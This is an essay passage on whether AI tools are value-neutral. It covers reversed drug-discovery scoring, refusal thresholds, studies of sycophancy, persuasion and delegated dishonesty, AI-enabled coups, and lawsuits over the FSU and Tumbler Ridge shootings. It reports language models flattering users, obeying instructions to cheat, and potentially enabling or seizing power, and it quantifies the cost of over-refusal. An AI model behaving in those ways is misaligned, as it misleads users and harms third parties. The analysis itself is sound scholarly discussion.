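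Johnson's other argument is about the risk of error. Any program that draws conclusions from evidence will sometimes be wrong, and somebody has to decide which mistakes are worse. Courts in the United States use programs that estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. If F is the harm of wrongly flagging someone as dangerous, and M is the harm of missing someone who really is, the program should flag a defendant when the estimated risk is greater than

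F / (F + M)

If missing a dangerous person and wrongly flagging a harmless one are equally bad, the threshold for flagging someone is 50%. If missing a dangerous person is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and if wrongly flagging someone is nine times as bad, it rises to 90%. A defendant with an estimated risk of 30% would be flagged as dangerous at the 10% threshold but not at the other two. More data can improve the risk estimate but cannot determine how bad it is to lock up someone harmless.

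Engineers could avoid choosing the threshold by having the program report the 30% and letting a judge decide, which would make the program a passive tool. Johnson accepts that this might preserve a small role for the value-free ideal, but she thinks restricting programs to that role would make them implausibly limited. The engineers would still have to choose a type of model and decide how heavily to penalise different errors in training.

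Pitt could agree with nearly all of this, since he held that every human decision involves values. Johnson's argument is a stronger objection to the popular belief that a program is objective because it consists of mathematics.

The values in an algorithm's design affect its content more than its use. They influence who gets a high score, but they don't determine what anyone does with it. The same 30% score might lead a judge to detain someone and a charity to offer that person a place to live. The design does affect use a little, because a program designed to miss almost nobody suits a cautious judge better than a charity with only a few places. Still, proving that an algorithm is biased doesn't show that it favours bad uses, nor does the fact that it has both good and bad uses show that it is unbiased.

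### A drug-discovery program with its scoring reversed

In 2022, Urbina and colleagues tested how easily someone could use drug-design software to design toxic molecules. Their program generated possible medicines and scored them, with a penalty for any it predicted to be toxic. As a warning to others, they changed the scoring to reward toxicity. In less than six hours, the program produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted to be even more toxic. The researchers made none of them and did not publish the operational details.

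If someone reverses the sign of every score in Karnofsky's route planner, the program recommends the slow route through the city centre, using the same map and the same predictions. A 2026 review article, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, calls methods like the one in the drug software "indifferent to the sign of the objective they optimise".

This seems to illustrate Pitt's fourth premise well. The same program served opposite ends because people told it to look for different things. To understand the danger, we have to ask who can change the scoring and why they might do it.

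But only the search method was neutral in use, and people don't usually get a search method by itself. The program as designed favoured medicines over poisons because it penalised toxicity. By Miller's test, that penalty embodied a value, since it is hard to think of any reason for it except to avoid hurting patients. Urbina and colleagues had to remove this value before the program would serve the opposite end, and they could do so because they had access to the scoring. The program would not have been neutral for a customer who could only submit requests and so could not make that change.

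The penalty also created part of the danger, because a program can avoid toxic molecules only if it can predict which ones are toxic, and someone looking for poisons needs the same ability. Designers therefore can't always make a tool safer by leaving out its ability to predict harm, since the safe use may depend on it.

The experiment is only weak evidence about neutrality in effect. According to the review, it showed how easily someone could redirect the software, but nobody tested whether the new molecules were as toxic as predicted. An attacker would still have to make them, and the laboratory trial with novices showed how large the gap can be between knowing how to do something and being able to do it. Even though the software works equally well in both directions, it may not help both sides equally. A new medicine has to pass years of safety tests that a poisoner can skip, but far more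 people are trying to develop medicines. To know whether the software does more good than harm, someone would have to estimate the effect of all these factors, and the ease of changing a sign is only a small one.

### Assistants that refuse

Developers of AI assistants deliberately give them something like the penalty in the drug software. They train models to refuse some requests, and may add filters that block others. Such an assistant is not neutral in use. It may explain how vaccines work but refuse to help someone spread a disease. It can still be fairly neutral in content if it refuses the same requests from people of every party and nationality.

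Pitt would say that the values behind a refusal belong to the developer. That is true, but the developer isn't present when the user asks. The user is using a product that helps with some purposes and not others, so "it depends how you use it" describes it poorly.

Refusals are difficult mainly because people with good and bad intentions often ask for the same thing. Suppose 100,000 people ask an assistant about a dangerous subject and ten of them want to do harm. If the assistant refuses nine of the ten and 2% of everybody else, it turns away about 2,000 students, doctors and others with legitimate reasons, or more than 200 for each person it rightly refuses.

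Whether that is too many depends on the same formula as for the courts, with F now the harm of refusing a legitimate user and M the harm of helping a malicious one. About 0.45% of the people refused were malicious (9 out of 2,009). If helping a malicious user is 10,000 times as bad as refusing a legitimate one, refusal makes sense whenever the chance of malice exceeds about 0.01%, so the assistant's policy is easily justified. If it is only 100 times as bad, the threshold is about 1%, and the policy does more harm than good. Two developers who agree on all these facts could still train their models differently because they weigh the harms differently.

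A developer who removes all refusals from a model has also judged that no request is dangerous enough to justify refusing it. The resulting model would be more neutral in use, but the decision to release it would still reflect the developer's values.

In the 2026 dispute over "all lawful uses", Thayer argued against limits set by a supplier and Amodei argued for a supplier's limit on surveillance, but neither wanted a model with no limits on its use. A rule that permits all lawful uses still excludes unlawful ones, so they disagreed about who should set the limits.

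Thayer was writing about a military customer. The argument is much weaker for a product with hundreds of millions of unvetted users, some of whom will ignore the law.

The federal appeals court that ruled against Anthropic treated training a model to refuse tasks as a way of manipulating it. Calling this manipulation suggests that the model was neutral to begin with. But developers choose which answers to reward when they turn a text predictor into an assistant, so even an assistant that never refuses reflects their choices about how it should behave.

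Morrow, who rejects neutrality, warns against concluding too quickly that society should control what inventors make. Nobody can reliably predict how people will use an invention decades later, and inventors who expected punishment for every misuse might stop inventing. This is a good argument against punishing developers for harms nobody could foresee. It applies much less to a developer who has tested a model, found that it helps people do something dangerous, and released it unchanged.

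Costa and Andrade want engineers to consider moral values while designing a product, an approach called value sensitive design. They argue that only makers who have done this can truthfully say that the user alone is to blame for misuse.

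## The human user as the source of danger

People who blame only the user for misuse usually believe that a passive tool can do harm only through somebody's choice. A well-meaning user then makes the tool safe and a malicious one makes it dangerous, as Karnofsky argued in 2011. This view combines three claims:

1. The causal claim is that a person's act always comes between the tool's report and the harm.
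2. The moral claim is that the blame belongs to that person.
3. The practical claim is that restraining such people is the best way to prevent the harm.

The causal claim is true by definition, because a passive tool leaves every further action to a person. But the moral and practical claims don't follow from it. Suppose a manufacturer misprints the dose on a medicine bottle as 10 ml instead of 1 ml, and a nurse gives a patient that amount. The nurse acted last, but most of the blame belongs to the manufacturer, and correcting the label will protect more patients than disciplining nurses.

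Blame is also a poor guide to the best remedy. A burglar deserves all the blame for a burglary, but a better lock may prevent more burglaries than a longer prison sentence. Parents keep medicines away from toddlers, though nobody would blame a toddler for swallowing them.

Anyone who sorts users into well-meaning and malicious ones must also assume that users have settled aims before they consult the tool, and that good aims are enough to keep them from doing harm.

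### Advice that changes its users

Psychologists often measure honesty with a die-rolling game. Participants report what they rolled and earn more for higher numbers, so a large group of honest people should report an average of about 3.5. *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021) used this game to test advice written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Advice that encouraged lying made people much more dishonest, even when they knew an AI had written it, while advice that encouraged honesty had no effect.

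In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a similar game to see what happens when a machine does the reporting. Each of the ten rolls paid between one and six cents. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways.

| How people reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
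|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The dial let people profit from lies without ever telling the machine to lie. A second experiment had 801 participants, and those offered a machine could still report for themselves. About half of them used the machine, and their honesty varied in nearly the same way as in the first experiment. Each person was randomly offered a method, so the groups presumably began with similar morals.

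The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect. The dial had seven settings, only one of which counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have looked honest about 14% of the time. Some of the apparent cheating may have been carelessness, although clearer labels on the dial didn't change the result. The most anyone could earn from the rolls was 60 cents, and people may be more careful about lying when more is at stake.

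These machines also carried out instructions, so the experiment tested delegation rather than advice. Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that it improved behavior in a game where a group faces a shared danger.

Advice can also change how people treat each other. Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to flatter users or agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum's readers had judged that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

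Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Some talked to a model that endorsed their actions, and others to one that did not. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the flattering model felt about one point more "in the right" and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted that model more and were keener to use it again. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict, and the effects on their judgement were larger. In one of these, half the participants believed that a person had written the advice, but it had no more influence on them than on those who thought it came from an AI.

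The experiment had no neutral model for comparison, so part of the difference may have come from the critical model making people more willing to apologise than they were before. The experiment also measured what people intended to do, and all of them were in the United States. But people who presumably began with similar intentions ended with different ones because of how the researchers had set up the model.

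In the largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) instructed 19 models to change the opinions of 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Those with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved people's agreement with a statement by about 10.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 7 points for a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

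None of these experiments compared a model with a search engine. The 200-word message comes closest, because reading it is like reading a web page. But people who search can choose among pages that disagree, so we can't tell from these figures how much more persuasive a model is than a web search.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while using details about the participant added less than one point. More information also meant more errors. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the same instruction reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 one, which was probably the same size, so the researchers attributed the difference to the training OpenAI did after the model's initial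 training.

It is hard to say who the "user" was in these conversations. The plan to change people's minds came not from the people typing but from the researchers who wrote the model's instructions, who weren't in the conversations themselves. If a political party ran such a chatbot, it would make no sense to restrain the people who talk to it.

Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were paid, and that people may not put up with nine minutes of political argument from a chatbot in their free time. They also suggested that AI could come to persuade better than the best humans, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since reported that AI does better than experts.

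A defender of the claim about users can rightly reply that friends, newspapers and search results also change people, and that someone who refuses to apologise has still made a choice. This leaves the causal claim intact, but the practical claim depends on identifying dangerous users in advance. Anyone who had interviewed Cheng's participants beforehand would have found ordinary people in both groups.

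### Good intentions and an incomplete question

Karnofsky's idea of good intentions especially included a willingness to let other people impose checks and balances. Tallinn had already pointed out that someone could cause a disaster by accident, through a bug or "ambiguity in your questions". The two were discussing a user who wanted to take over the world, but the point applies equally to a well-meaning one.

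Suppose a village council asks an AI assistant for the cheapest way to protect 40 houses from a river. The assistant recommends raising the riverbank for £200,000 instead of paying £500,000 to let the water spread over fields upstream. The bank protects the 40 houses, but the water it holds back floods 60 houses in the next village. The council meant no harm, and the assistant correctly answered its question, which didn't mention the other village.

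Even if the council had asked a complete question, it might have been in trouble, because none of its members could tell whether the assistant's model of the river was right. The people who chose cars with a language model couldn't detect its errors either, even though cargo space is much easier to look up than the behaviour of a flood. The medical trial with members of the public showed that omissions are also common.

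A human engineer would probably have asked what was downstream. An assistant could ask too, but whether it does depends largely on how its developer trained it. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering answers were less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or address that person's point of view. An assistant that tries to please the council may similarly overlook the neighbours.

The claim that a tool is safe with well-meaning users changes if we say that a council that ignores its neighbours is careless, and that careless people aren't really well-meaning. The claim is then that the tool is safe with users who are well-meaning, careful and well informed, and a product with hundreds of millions of customers will have many who are not all three.

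Well-meaning users can even do as much harm in total as malicious ones, because there are so many more of them. Suppose a million people use an assistant and 100 of them are malicious. Each malicious user has a 1% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm, and each of the others has a 0.1% chance of causing one unit by mistake:

malicious users: 100 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 1,000

everyone else: 999,900 × 0.001 × 1 ≈ 1,000

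Removing every malicious user would prevent only half of the harm.

Karnofsky's condition about checks and balances is more useful than the one about good intentions. If the council had needed the next village's consent, somebody there would have had a strong reason to ask where the water would go. Such a check protects people from a mistaken council as well as a selfish one, as long as the neighbours hear about the plan and can get competent, independent advice.

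### Users who no longer need other people

The most powerful users are the hardest to check. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Until now, such a group has needed many other people to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and technical experts. Any of them might refuse, work slowly or warn somebody. If AI systems can do these people's work, the group needs fewer of them.

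A passive tool can replace only some of these people. It can't occupy a television station, but it could do the work of strategists, lawyers, weapons designers and intelligence analysts, who would otherwise have to know about the plan. Suppose a plot needs 20 such experts, and each has a 10% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the tool replaces 17 of them, the chance rises to 0.9³, or about 73%. Real plotters would choose people they trusted, which would raise both figures, but three experts would still be less likely to expose the plot than 20.

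The argument assumes that machines will carry out orders that people would refuse. Köbis and colleagues tested this on a small scale. In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a person and for a machine that would report die rolls on their behalf. In another, the instructions were for declaring income, and the tax on it went to the Red Cross. When the instructions called for cheating as much as possible, human assistants obeyed about 25% to 40% of the time, although refusing cost them money. Language models obeyed about 60% of the time in the tax game and about 95% of the time with the die.

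People asked machines for hardly more cheating than they asked of humans. In the die task they asked for no more, and in the tax game they told machines to declare 83% of the income and humans to declare 85%. The machines were more obedient. This is weak evidence about coups, since the models were from 2025 or earlier and a model that will lie about a die may still refuse to help overthrow a government. But it shows how much protection can come from human assistants who are free to refuse, and how easily an employer could lose that protection without noticing.

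One objection is that the plotters' opponents will have AI too. Almost everyone would lose from a coup, including most rich and powerful people, and they could use their own systems to detect and resist one. Courts, elections and ordinary loyalties would still exist even if a president had excellent advice. This objection is convincing as long as many people have systems of similar quality. It is weaker if one government or company is many months ahead of everybody else, or if events move too fast for courts and parliaments to respond.

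A commenter in a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong raised another difficulty for the plotters. People who use AI to seize power have to trust it, and they can't easily ask other people to check its work. A cautious leader might therefore decide against trying. The commenter concluded, more worryingly, that a less cautious leader would make it very easy for an AI system with aims of its own to take power instead.

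The argument is much stronger for agents that could replace soldiers and civil servants than for a tool that only gives advice. However good the advice, a leader would still have to persuade a lot of armed people to obey. But the tool would make it easier to plan in secret, and perhaps to work out whom to approach first.

### Screening users, limiting tools and defending targets

There are three main ways to reduce misuse. A developer can screen users and give only some access, or it can limit the tool, for example by training it to refuse certain requests. The third way is to defend the target, so that an attack fails or does less damage no matter who attempts it.

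The table uses the earlier example of marginal risk to make a rough comparison of hypothetical versions of each remedy. In that example, of the people who wanted to do harm, one was expected to succeed with a search engine and six with an AI assistant. People the assistant turns away go back to a search engine unless they can find another model that is just as good.

| Remedy | Expected successes if no other model is as good | Expected successes if an equally good model has no restrictions |
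|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| Screening that keeps out 90% of these people | 1.5 | 6 |
| Limits that stop the assistant from helping 80% of them | 2 | 6 |
| A defence that makes every attempt half as likely to succeed | 3 | 3 |

Screening and limits look best in the middle column but achieve nothing in the last. A developer ahead of its competitors can therefore do a lot by itself, but only until they catch up.

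Screening works well when few people need a dangerous ability and they can be identified, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. It works badly for a general assistant with hundreds of millions of users, because malicious people are rare and have the same sort of accounts as everyone else. It also does nothing about people whose aims change after they get access, or about the village council. It fails completely if the dangerous user runs the screening.

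Limits on the tool work when dangerous requests look different from legitimate ones. They also have to be specific. Köbis and colleagues tested various warnings meant to stop models from cheating. In the die-roll task, three of the four models still cheated more often than not after a general reminder about fairness and integrity. The most effective warning flatly prohibited misreporting die rolls and came at the end of the user's message. A developer can't write a separate prohibition for every way people might want to cheat.

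People can also get around limits by training their own model, and a political campaign would not need a large company's permission to do so. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small model that anyone can download and added a second model, which picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. The small model's effect on opinions rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

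Limits are more promising against harm that the user doesn't intend. Someone who wants honest advice about a quarrel has no reason to look for a way around a model's training. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require developers to test models for sycophancy before releasing them. Without a common rule, a company that made its assistant more critical might lose customers to one whose assistant still flattered them, since participants in their study preferred the flattering model.

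Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding controls like the profit dial, which let people claim they didn't know what the machine would do. They also want people to have the option of doing the task themselves, which 74% of participants in the later experiments said they would prefer in future.

Defending the target doesn't depend on who the attacker is or which model they use. Once a flaw in a program is patched, even an attacker with the best AI can't exploit it. But somebody has to know what the target is and be able to change it, and defence costs money even if no attack comes. Defence is especially difficult when the target is a person's opinion. Labelling AI advice won't do much, because Cheng's participants were influenced just as strongly when they knew the advice came from an AI. Teaching people to recognise flattery might help more, but the researchers proposed this without testing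 it.

Defending against a seizure of power means protecting a set of institutions. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend limits too, such as training models to refuse to help with coups. But a leader who controls a model may be able to have that training removed, so the three researchers also want several institutions to have access to the strongest systems. A parliament with the same model as the president could at least use it to work out what the president might be planning.

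## Legal responsibility when a tool supplies information for a crime

When someone uses a tool to commit a crime, the victims can sue the tool's maker as well as the criminal, because two parties can be liable for the same injury. Victims of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University are suing OpenAI because the accused gunman had talked to ChatGPT for months. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool and that it gave him facts anyone could have looked up. US judges have considered the general-purpose argument since the days of the video recorder.

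### Video recorders, social networks and internet connections

In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios tried to hold Sony responsible for people who copied television programmes with its Betamax recorder. The US Supreme Court ruled five to four for Sony. A company may sell a copying device that has substantial lawful uses, such as recording a programme to watch later, even if some buyers break the law with it.

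In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding the group. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies' algorithms recommended any content to anyone likely to want it, and they had given the group no special help.

Record companies won a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers after they were repeatedly accused of piracy. In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled for Cox, holding that a provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intended them to use its service to infringe. A provider has that intent only if it encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it.

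These decisions protect companies that offer something useful to everybody without aiming it at wrongdoing. OpenAI similarly described ChatGPT as a "general-purpose tool" with hundreds of millions of legitimate daily users, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*.

The comparison with ChatGPT is imperfect. Sony lost contact with a recorder once it was sold, while every ChatGPT conversation runs on computers that OpenAI controls. Cox won even though it had continuing contact with its customers, so contact alone is not enough to make a company liable. But Cox carried everyone's data in the same way, while ChatGPT writes a separate answer to each user.

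The FSU plaintiffs are also making a different sort of claim, largely alleging negligence and defective design by OpenAI itself. The three Supreme Court cases concerned responsibility for someone else's wrong, for which judges usually require knowledge or intent. For negligence and defective design, the plaintiffs have to prove that OpenAI was careless or sold a defective product, and that this helped to cause the deaths, but not that OpenAI wanted a shooting.

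### Who wrote the answer

Online services in the United States have another protection, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which grew out of two lawsuits. In 1991 a federal judge ruled that CompuServe was not responsible for a defamatory newsletter it carried, because it had not checked the contents. In 1995 a New York judge ruled that Prodigy could be responsible for a user's post, partly because it did screen what users wrote. A company could therefore protect itself by not checking content, an incentive that Congress removed when it passed Section 230 in 1996.

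Under Section 230, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. The law's definition of a provider includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

A search engine usually meets this test. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that Google was immune from a claim by a man who had searched for his own name. The results page had run together two neighbouring entries from a list of court cases, which made him seem connected with a case of child indecency. Google's software had cut and displayed the text, but another website had supplied every word. If an AI assistant had read the same list and written a sentence accusing him, its developer would have struggled to name anyone else who had provided that sentence. A Google results page can now include both kinds of text, with an AI summary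 above the links.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing in 2023, "I don't think Section 230 is even the right framework," according to Semafor. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of the FSU victims, still expects the company to rely on Section 230. Her *Complaint* (2026) argues that ChatGPT reasons, analyses and communicates directly with users, instead of storing what other people post. It also argues that OpenAI is responsible for creating the information it uses for training. The training argument is weak because other people wrote most of that text, but the argument about direct communication is much stronger.

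A defender can argue that the facts in an answer still come from other people, and that courts let services make small edits to users' posts without losing their immunity. This argument is strongest when an assistant quotes a web page word for word, because that is close to what Google did in 2016. It is weaker when a model turns hundreds of pages into a new paragraph, which goes far beyond small edits.

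Some judges have also narrowed the protection for services that only rank content. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended videos of a choking "challenge". A federal appeals court decided that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not cover them. If other courts agree, search engines could lose some of their protection too, and the legal gap between them and AI assistants would shrink.

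If a chatbot developer argues that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's answers as the developer's own speech, it becomes harder for the developer to argue that somebody else provided them.

### The Florida State University suits

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales and wounded several other people on Florida State University's campus in Tallahassee. Police arrested Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old student, who pleaded not guilty. Joshi, Chabba's widow, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court on 10 May 2026. Survivors brought their own suits that summer. The *Elizabeth Mall complaint* (2026) also names Altman as a defendant. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reports that Reese Gourley sued in August.

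Joshi makes three main allegations about ChatGPT. The first is that it supplied information that Ikner used in his planning. The second is that it shaped the conversation by flattering him, accepting his framing and asking questions that kept him talking, and that it "inflamed and encouraged" his delusions. The third is that it failed to "connect the dots" in months of messages about loneliness, depression, extremist politics, guns and earlier shootings, and never passed the conversation to a human reviewer.

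Parts of her account help OpenAI. She acknowledges that ChatGPT advised Ikner to see a therapist and twice gave him the number of a suicide hotline. Much of what he discussed with it was ordinary, including homework, exercise and dating.

OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find "broadly across public sources on the internet" and had not encouraged anything illegal or harmful (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit*).

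In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss one of the suits, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Curley, 2026). *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Capriel, 2026) reports that Joshi told the court in mid-October that the First Amendment does not shield the company. Later that month, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss three suits, arguing that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026). *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs amended several complaints and that OpenAI asked for dismissal again in late November. The judge had not announced a decision by early December.

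At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides only whether the law would give them a remedy. If the suits proceed, the plaintiffs will still have to prove what ChatGPT did and what effect it had.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April and said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder". But someone who answers a stranger's question is not usually guilty of murder unless he knows about the crime and means to help, so the comparison assumes that ChatGPT had this knowledge and intent, which is in dispute. Uthmeier also brought a civil suit in June, and in September he asked a state court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google,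 Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

### Facts from public sources

Soon after Joshi sued, the libertarian magazine *Reason* published Brown's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, which argues that ChatGPT gave neutral information in answer to questions that did not obviously show murderous intent. People ask how guns work because they hunt or want to protect themselves, and they ask about past shootings because they study them or fear the next one. Brown thinks Ikner could have found the same information with a basic internet search, and that refusing such questions would inconvenience many harmless people without stopping a determined criminal.

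The argument that a search engine would have supplied the same facts is mainly about causation. In a civil case, the plaintiff generally has to show a more than 50% chance that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's wrong. If a man with only a search engine would have found the same facts and carried out the same attack 95% of the time, there is a 5% chance that the chatbot's facts made the difference, and a claim based on those facts fails.

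The allegation that ChatGPT encouraged Ikner is different. Suppose that without months of sympathetic conversation, there was only a 40% chance that he would have gone ahead. There would then be a 60% chance that the conversation made the difference, regardless of how many of the facts were on public websites. Brown's comparison with a search engine does not address this, because a page of links does not praise the user or ask follow-up questions.

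But Joshi will find it much harder to prove encouragement than the supply of facts, which the chat logs record. In the experiments on flattering models described in the previous section, people became more convinced they were right about a quarrel. That is very different from committing a shooting, and a jury would have to decide what one particular man would have done if he had never used ChatGPT.

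The 50% rule can also leave a real danger without a remedy. Suppose AI assistants raised the number of attacks in a country from 10 a year to 15. Victims with no other evidence could show only a one in three chance that their attack was among the additional five, so all 15 suits would fail. A developer could therefore win every case even though its product had considerable marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond existing tools.

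### The same questions typed into a search engine

Brown also argues that the warning signs are obvious only in hindsight. Ikner may have asked his questions in separate sessions, with hundreds of unrelated messages in between. If he had typed them into a search engine, its owner would have received the same scattered questions.

The tool's owner might have been able to connect a user's separate questions. Search companies can store users' queries under their accounts, and prosecutors often use these histories as evidence after a crime, but few people think a search company should have read the history beforehand and called the police. If storing queries were enough to create a duty to review and report them, search companies would have had that duty for years.

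Joshi alleges that, besides asking questions, Ikner repeatedly told ChatGPT that he was lonely, that other people had bullied him and that he felt he did not fit in. He also uploaded photographs. People sometimes type their troubles into a search box, but they have little reason to explain them at length because they cannot discuss them with a results page. An assistant encourages people to explain and gives better answers when they do, so its developer can end up with a far more revealing record.

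A chatbot also uses the record, because it produces each reply from the text that came before, whereas a search engine can rank pages well without relating today's question to one from last month. Joshi alleges that shortly before the shooting, ChatGPT mentioned that Ikner had recently become a Christian, and her lawyers take this as proof that it had some memory. If a company uses what a customer said last month to make a conversation friendlier, its argument that nobody could expect it to use the same information to notice danger is less convincing.

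Brown replies that nobody knows whether ChatGPT had access to the other worrying conversations when a new one began. This is a good point, and chat logs alone may not show whether it did. A language model can draw on an earlier conversation only if other software adds some of it to the model's input. On 10 April 2025, a week before the shooting, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could refer to all of a paying user's past conversations. Before that, it had stored a more limited set of details. The plaintiffs would need records of what the software supplied to the model each time, which OpenAI may have to produce if the case continues.

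Even with a complete record, a reviewer might not have recognized the danger, because most lonely people who are interested in guns and past shootings never hurt anyone. The pattern is far clearer to a reader who knows what happened than to a reviewer who sees thousands of similar accounts.

### When a company has to warn somebody

US law does not usually require people to protect strangers from a third person. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who knows, or ought to know, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the likely victim.

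Plaintiffs in another set of cases want to extend this duty to OpenAI. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had closed Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence, without telling the police. The plaintiffs in 41 suits allege that two employees who reviewed the account found a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). OpenAI says it had concluded that the case did not meet its threshold for telling the police. Altman apologised to the town in April.

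OpenAI argues that a therapist's duty does not apply to it because neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also points out that none of the more than 10,000 messages on Van Rootselaar's later account mentioned the school. The licence seems a weak basis for the distinction, since people can confide in a chatbot as they would in a therapist. A better basis is that a therapist has met the patient and is professionally trained to judge whether a threat is serious. An employee who reads a flagged conversation has neither advantage, though the employee may have thousands of messages as evidence.

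The lawsuits over the two shootings concern different duties. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the plaintiffs allege that people at OpenAI had read the conversations and recognised the danger, so the question is whether they had to pass on what they knew. Joshi alleges that nobody at OpenAI reviewed Ikner's conversations. She can win on this point only if the company had a duty to review them, which is a much broader duty because it would apply to every user's conversations.

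Brown fears that liability would make companies report anyone who mentions guns or mental health, which would expose innocent people to the police and take officers' time away from real threats. How bad this would be depends on what the company has to do. Suppose 100 million people use an assistant and 20 of them are planning an attack. Software flags 18 of the 20 and one in 10,000 of the other users. Human reviewers then dismiss 99% of the harmless flagged conversations and, by mistake, three of the real ones.

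| What the company reports | Real threats | Harmless users | Harmless users for each real threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the software flags | 18 | about 10,000 | about 560 |
| Only what reviewers think credible | 15 | about 100 | about 7 |

Brown's prediction fits the top row. A duty to report only what a reviewer has judged credible would produce results closer to the bottom row, if reviewers are as accurate as they are in these invented figures. Real reviewers may be less accurate, since they read the same conversations that the software misjudged.

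Under the narrower duty, a company is liable only for threats its employees have found, so it can reduce its liability by reviewing fewer conversations. Congress would recognise this problem from the Prodigy case. Gold reports that OpenAI has described a process in which a person checks flagged accounts and decides whether to notify the authorities. If a court punished OpenAI for a reviewer's mistake but let off a competitor with no reviewers, it would discourage companies from reviewing conversations. To avoid this, legislators could require every large developer to have a reasonable review process and protect those that follow one in good faith.

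More reviewing also means less privacy. Joshi's lawyers think OpenAI should have used safeguards including a permanent record of the topics each user discusses, their behaviour and their mood, which software could check for signs of danger. Software might have identified Ikner this way, but the record would also be a psychological profile of every user, including people who turned to a chatbot because they did not want anyone to know what was troubling them.

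Courts have not settled how private conversations with ChatGPT are. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of Van Rootselaar's chat logs. OpenAI had cited the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of people's electronic messages, but she found the company had not shown that the law applies to ChatGPT, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She allowed only narrow redactions that the plaintiffs requested, including of instructions for making weapons. The logs are due to become public on 8 December, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. On 17 December, Corley will hear OpenAI's request to have the cases tried in British Columbia instead.

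### Whether a chatbot is a product

If ChatGPT is a product, the plaintiffs can use product liability law, under which a maker can be liable for a dangerous defect even if it was not careless. This law developed for things like cars and power tools. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to apply it to a book, *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, after two readers relied on the book, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The judges treated the book's contents as ideas, not as a product. They distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like a compass.

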